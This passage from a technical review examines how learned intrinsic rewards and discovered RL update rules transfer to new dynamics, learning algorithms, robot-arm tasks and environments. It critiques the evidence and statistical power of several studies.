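Zheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that learned rewards generalise to changes in the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. This is technically correct, because reversing the controls changes those probabilities. But an agent with reversed controls can still reach the same cells in one step, and the diagonal moves let an agent reach more neighbouring cells. Neither change blocks a route or makes a move unreliable.

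A reward that depends only on changes of state could easily mislead an agent when a route is blocked. Suppose that in the first episode the network gives 1 for reaching A and 0.6 for reaching C, and both are two steps away. With the agents' discount of 0.9, these rewards are worth 0.9 and 0.54 at the start, so a trained agent would try A first, as it should. If a new wall makes the walk to A eight steps long, A is worth only 0.48 and the agent would prefer C. Ignoring the outer discount, trying A first is still the best plan for the lifetime. The network's rewards were right for the old distances, and the transfer tests don't show that they would adjust to new ones.

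### A different learner

Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network with actor-critic agents, which combine policy gradient with a learned estimate of future reward. They then gave the frozen reward to agents that learn by Q-learning. A Q-learning agent has no separate policy. It estimates the return from each action and updates the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r_\eta + \bar\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

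It then usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward was useful to these agents too. This is the only test in the table of a new learning algorithm, and it covers one algorithm in one small room.

A reward learned for a policy-gradient agent will probably work less well for a Q-learning agent. A reward ten times as large moves a policy-gradient agent's policy ten times as far, but a Q-learning agent that starts with all its estimates at zero would make the same greedy choices with either reward. If the outer loop has used the size of the reward to control how fast the agent commits, a Q-learning agent will miss that part of the guidance.

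Non-stationary ABC would be a more demanding test. In that environment, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before A and C swapped values, which made the actor-critic agent's policy more random. Suppose a Q-learning agent has estimates of 0.8 for the final step to A and −0.8 for the final step to C, α is 0.1, and the reward for reaching A falls to −0.5 for three episodes. The estimate for A falls to 0.67, 0.55 and 0.45. It is still the highest, so the agent keeps going to A almost as often as before.

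A reward may also compensate for a fault in the original learner that the new one doesn't have. The worm-eating forager needed a heavy weight on untried actions to make up for its poor memory, so an agent with a better memory might do better with a much smaller weight. The bonus that corrected Lidayan and colleagues' over-exploring bandit agents could make an agent without that fault explore too little.

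Zheng and colleagues compared Q-learning agents trained on the learned reward with Q-learning agents trained on the extrinsic reward. To measure how much performance is lost in transfer, they would also have needed a reward learned for Q-learning agents. Their meta-gradient method can't easily produce one, because choosing the action with the highest estimated value isn't differentiable. The black-box method of Pappalardo and colleagues could, because it doesn't differentiate through the learner, but they used only PPO agents.

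### Robot arms with new positions and new jobs

Pappalardo and colleagues ran separate experiments on three tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The tasks were reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. For each one, they trained a reward network on 50 positions of the goal or object and tested it on 50 others. A new agent had only 4,000 steps of experience to learn from.

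Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded much more often than agents trained on the frequent, hand-designed extrinsic reward. Agents given only a sparse success-or-failure signal made little or no progress. The success rate was no lower in the 50 new positions than in the training positions, so the network had not simply memorised the training set.

The averages cover three runs of the outer loop for learned rewards and five runs for extrinsic rewards. A 95 percent interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs and 1.2 with five. The large differences probably exceed this uncertainty, but small ones may not. Pappalardo and colleagues also chose tasks on which the frequent extrinsic reward led to some progress within 4,000 steps, which excludes the tasks where exploration is hardest.

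The three tasks need different amounts of exploration. In the reaching task, the agent doesn't observe the goal's position and has to find it by getting there, like the hidden goal in the four rooms. In the door and button tasks, the agent observes the object's position, so a reward for moving the gripper to the button and pushing it would work wherever the button is, without encouraging any search.

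A fourth experiment, on the ML10 benchmark, trained one network on ten classes of task and tested it on five others. Success was considerably lower on the new classes than on the training classes, even though most of the new classes closely resemble a training class. The agents still improved on their random starting policies.

| New class | Most similar training class | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
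| Close a door | Open a door | Opposite direction |
| Open a drawer | Close a drawer | Opposite direction |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | Sweep a puck off a table | Where the puck must end up |
| Place a puck on a shelf | Pick up a puck and place it | Where the puck must end up |
| Pull a lever | None | New object and movement |

One possible explanation is that the network treats a new class as the familiar one that looks most like it. The observation doesn't identify the task, and the agent gets the same −0.2 at the end of every failed episode, whatever the task is. Until the agent succeeds and gets a positive signal, the network can infer the task only from the positions and orientations of the objects. If it treated a door that the arm had to close as one to open, it would reward the wrong movement, and the agent's two policy updates leave little time to discover the mistake. Pappalardo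 and colleagues didn't examine the rewards on the new classes, so this is only a guess. Recording the reward while a scripted arm opens and then closes the door would test it.

They also trained a network that outputs an advantage, which scores each action on its own, instead of a reward, which also gives credit to earlier actions. It did slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ML10 training classes. It also succeeded much less often on the new classes, so the drop is probably due more to training a network on only ten classes of task than to using a reward.

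### Programs in four new environments

Alet and colleagues' programs carry no trained weights from one environment to another. The group argues that methods which transfer weights had generalised only between very similar tasks, and the ML10 results fit that view.

Alet and colleagues took the 2,000 best programs from the grid world and tried them in Lunar Lander and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Both environments give the agent a short list of numbers instead of an image, and lifetimes are 15 to 20 times longer than the 2,500 steps of the original search. In each environment, more than 90 percent of the programs that had scored significantly well in the grid world also did well. Lunar Lander isn't a fully independent test, because they had used it to search for the formula that combines the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards.

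They then tested the best 16 programs on two simulated robots with continuous actions, a four-legged Ant and a one-legged Hopper, over lifetimes of 500,000 steps. The weak baselines used a constant intrinsic reward of 0, −1 or 1, or random noise. The published bonuses included ICM and random network distillation. The table gives the mean reward per episode as an interval of one standard deviation either side of each group's mean.

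| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published bonuses | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly beat the weak baselines. One of those baselines may have been weaker than it should have been, because the formula for combining rewards divides by 1 plus the intrinsic reward, which means dividing by zero when the intrinsic reward is −1.

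Alet and colleagues call the programs statistically equivalent to the published bonuses, but the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. Each algorithm had two trials, so the published group had only six runs. In Hopper, the published bonuses scored about 40 points higher, and the standard error of that difference was about 45, so the programs could plausibly be anywhere from 130 points worse to 50 points better.

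Even with these reservations, this is the widest transfer of any learned intrinsic reward covered here. A program of seven modules can't store a route through the grid world or the position of a goal, so whatever helped the robots must have been fairly general. It is probably also what makes hand-designed bonuses useful in many environments.

### A new corridor

The held-out task, KeyCorridor, has a key and a locked door like the two tasks in Metoyer's search, but it also has several other closed doors, and the key is in a side room. Metoyer picked it with a rule fixed in advance, which required the better of two baselines to score between 0.05 and 0.85 so that the task was neither too hard nor too easy. The better baseline scored 0.053 on KeyCorridor, and the three other candidates did not qualify. The scores below are again success rates averaged over all of training, with 20 new agents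 per reward.

| Reward added to the task's own | Score | Agents that solved the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward transferred better than the other reward from the search, novelty, or no intrinsic reward. It was still 0.31 behind the hand-designed reward, which on this task counts only picking up a key and opening the locked door. No search over the events used here could have found that reward, because they don't distinguish the locked door from other doors. The gap therefore shows how much an agent can gain from being told which events matter, not how far the search fell short. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward used general events, that reward did much worse than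 the CMA-ES reward.

Metoyer offers a plausible explanation for the gap. The CMA-ES reward gives a bonus for the first door or box that the agent toggles in an episode and none for later ones. In the training tasks, the first door was the locked one. In KeyCorridor, the agent may use up the bonus on an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. He didn't record door events, so he couldn't check this. If he is right, the reward encodes something close to a fact about the training tasks, namely that there is one door and it matters. He recommends searching for rewards on tasks with different structures, including several doors and distracting objects.

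### Update rules and varied training

Discovered update rules also provide evidence on training variety. They determine how an agent learns from its rewards, without adding an intrinsic reward. In an early example, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a method that discovers both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The rule discovered on simple task families, such as grid worlds, transferred to Atari games.

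Oh and colleagues scaled this idea up in 2025. They discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of game-like environments not used to discover it. They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that the rules work well in environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents with many more parameters than those used for discovery. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the amount of experience.

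Learned update rules can transfer between observation spaces because their inputs are the agent's actions, rewards and predictions rather than its observations. A reward network trained on images of a grid, by contrast, can't take a list of joint angles as input. But an update rule has no direct information about whether a room is new. Alet and colleagues criticize an earlier learned objective for this, arguing that efficient exploration needs information about states.

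A much smaller experiment shows how much a rule's success can depend on the agents that use it. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaces human-designed training games with 16 games whose dynamics and rewards come from random neural networks. It trains a new update rule on these games and compares it with an untrained rule, Disco103 and DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks. The table gives mean returns on six human-designed tasks, with five agents per method.

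| Task | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule trained on random games beat the untrained rule on all 26 games that Gaspard tried, including four random games held out from training. Training on random games can therefore produce a rule that transfers to human-designed games, though DQN did better on all six of the human-designed games. The gains were also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once, so another run might produce a better or worse rule.

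Disco103's results are more relevant to whether learned rules transfer to new agents. Breakout is one of the Atari games used to discover Disco103, yet here the rule scored barely more than an untrained one. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps. Oh and colleagues had used image-based agents trained for up to 200 million steps. They tested their rules on larger agents with more data, and the rules may work less well on smaller agents with less data. The agent, the observations and the length of training all differ between the two studies, so we can't tell which matters most.

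### General guidance or a shared goal?

The transfer tests in Random ABC can't distinguish a general exploration rule from the stored sequence "try A, then C, then return to the better one". The sequence would still work with reversed controls, diagonal moves or a switch to Q-learning, because none of these changes the objects or the range of values each can have. The tests show only that the reward isn't tied to particular actions or to one learning algorithm.

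The robot arms are similar and new positions leave the job unchanged, so a reward that describes the job will transfer even if it gives no guidance on exploring. When Pappalardo and colleagues changed the job, much of the benefit disappeared, as one would expect if the network had mostly learned what the training tasks have in common. This result doesn't rule out that the network also learned an exploration strategy, because even a good strategy may be useless to an agent that is then rewarded for the wrong movement.

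The programs of Alet and colleagues are better evidence of general guidance because they contain no goal, but their guidance on when to stop exploring is based on elapsed time. Zheng and colleagues saw a more interesting ability in the four rooms, where the agent stopped exploring because it had found what it was looking for, but they report no test of this ability in a different kind of environment.

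Whether an outer loop can learn a broader version of that ability should depend on how varied its worlds are. Suppose an agent in the four rooms finds a goal worth 1 in episode 12, and that some worlds also contain a second goal worth 3. Searching for it takes 20 episodes, in which the agent earns nothing. If a fraction q of the worlds has a second goal, stopping earns 188 over the remaining episodes, ignoring discounting, and searching earns

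$$168\,(1 + 2q)$$

on average. Searching is better once q exceeds about 0.06. An outer loop that met a second goal in one lifetime out of 50 should still teach agents to stop at the first goal, while one that met it in one lifetime out of ten should teach them to keep looking.
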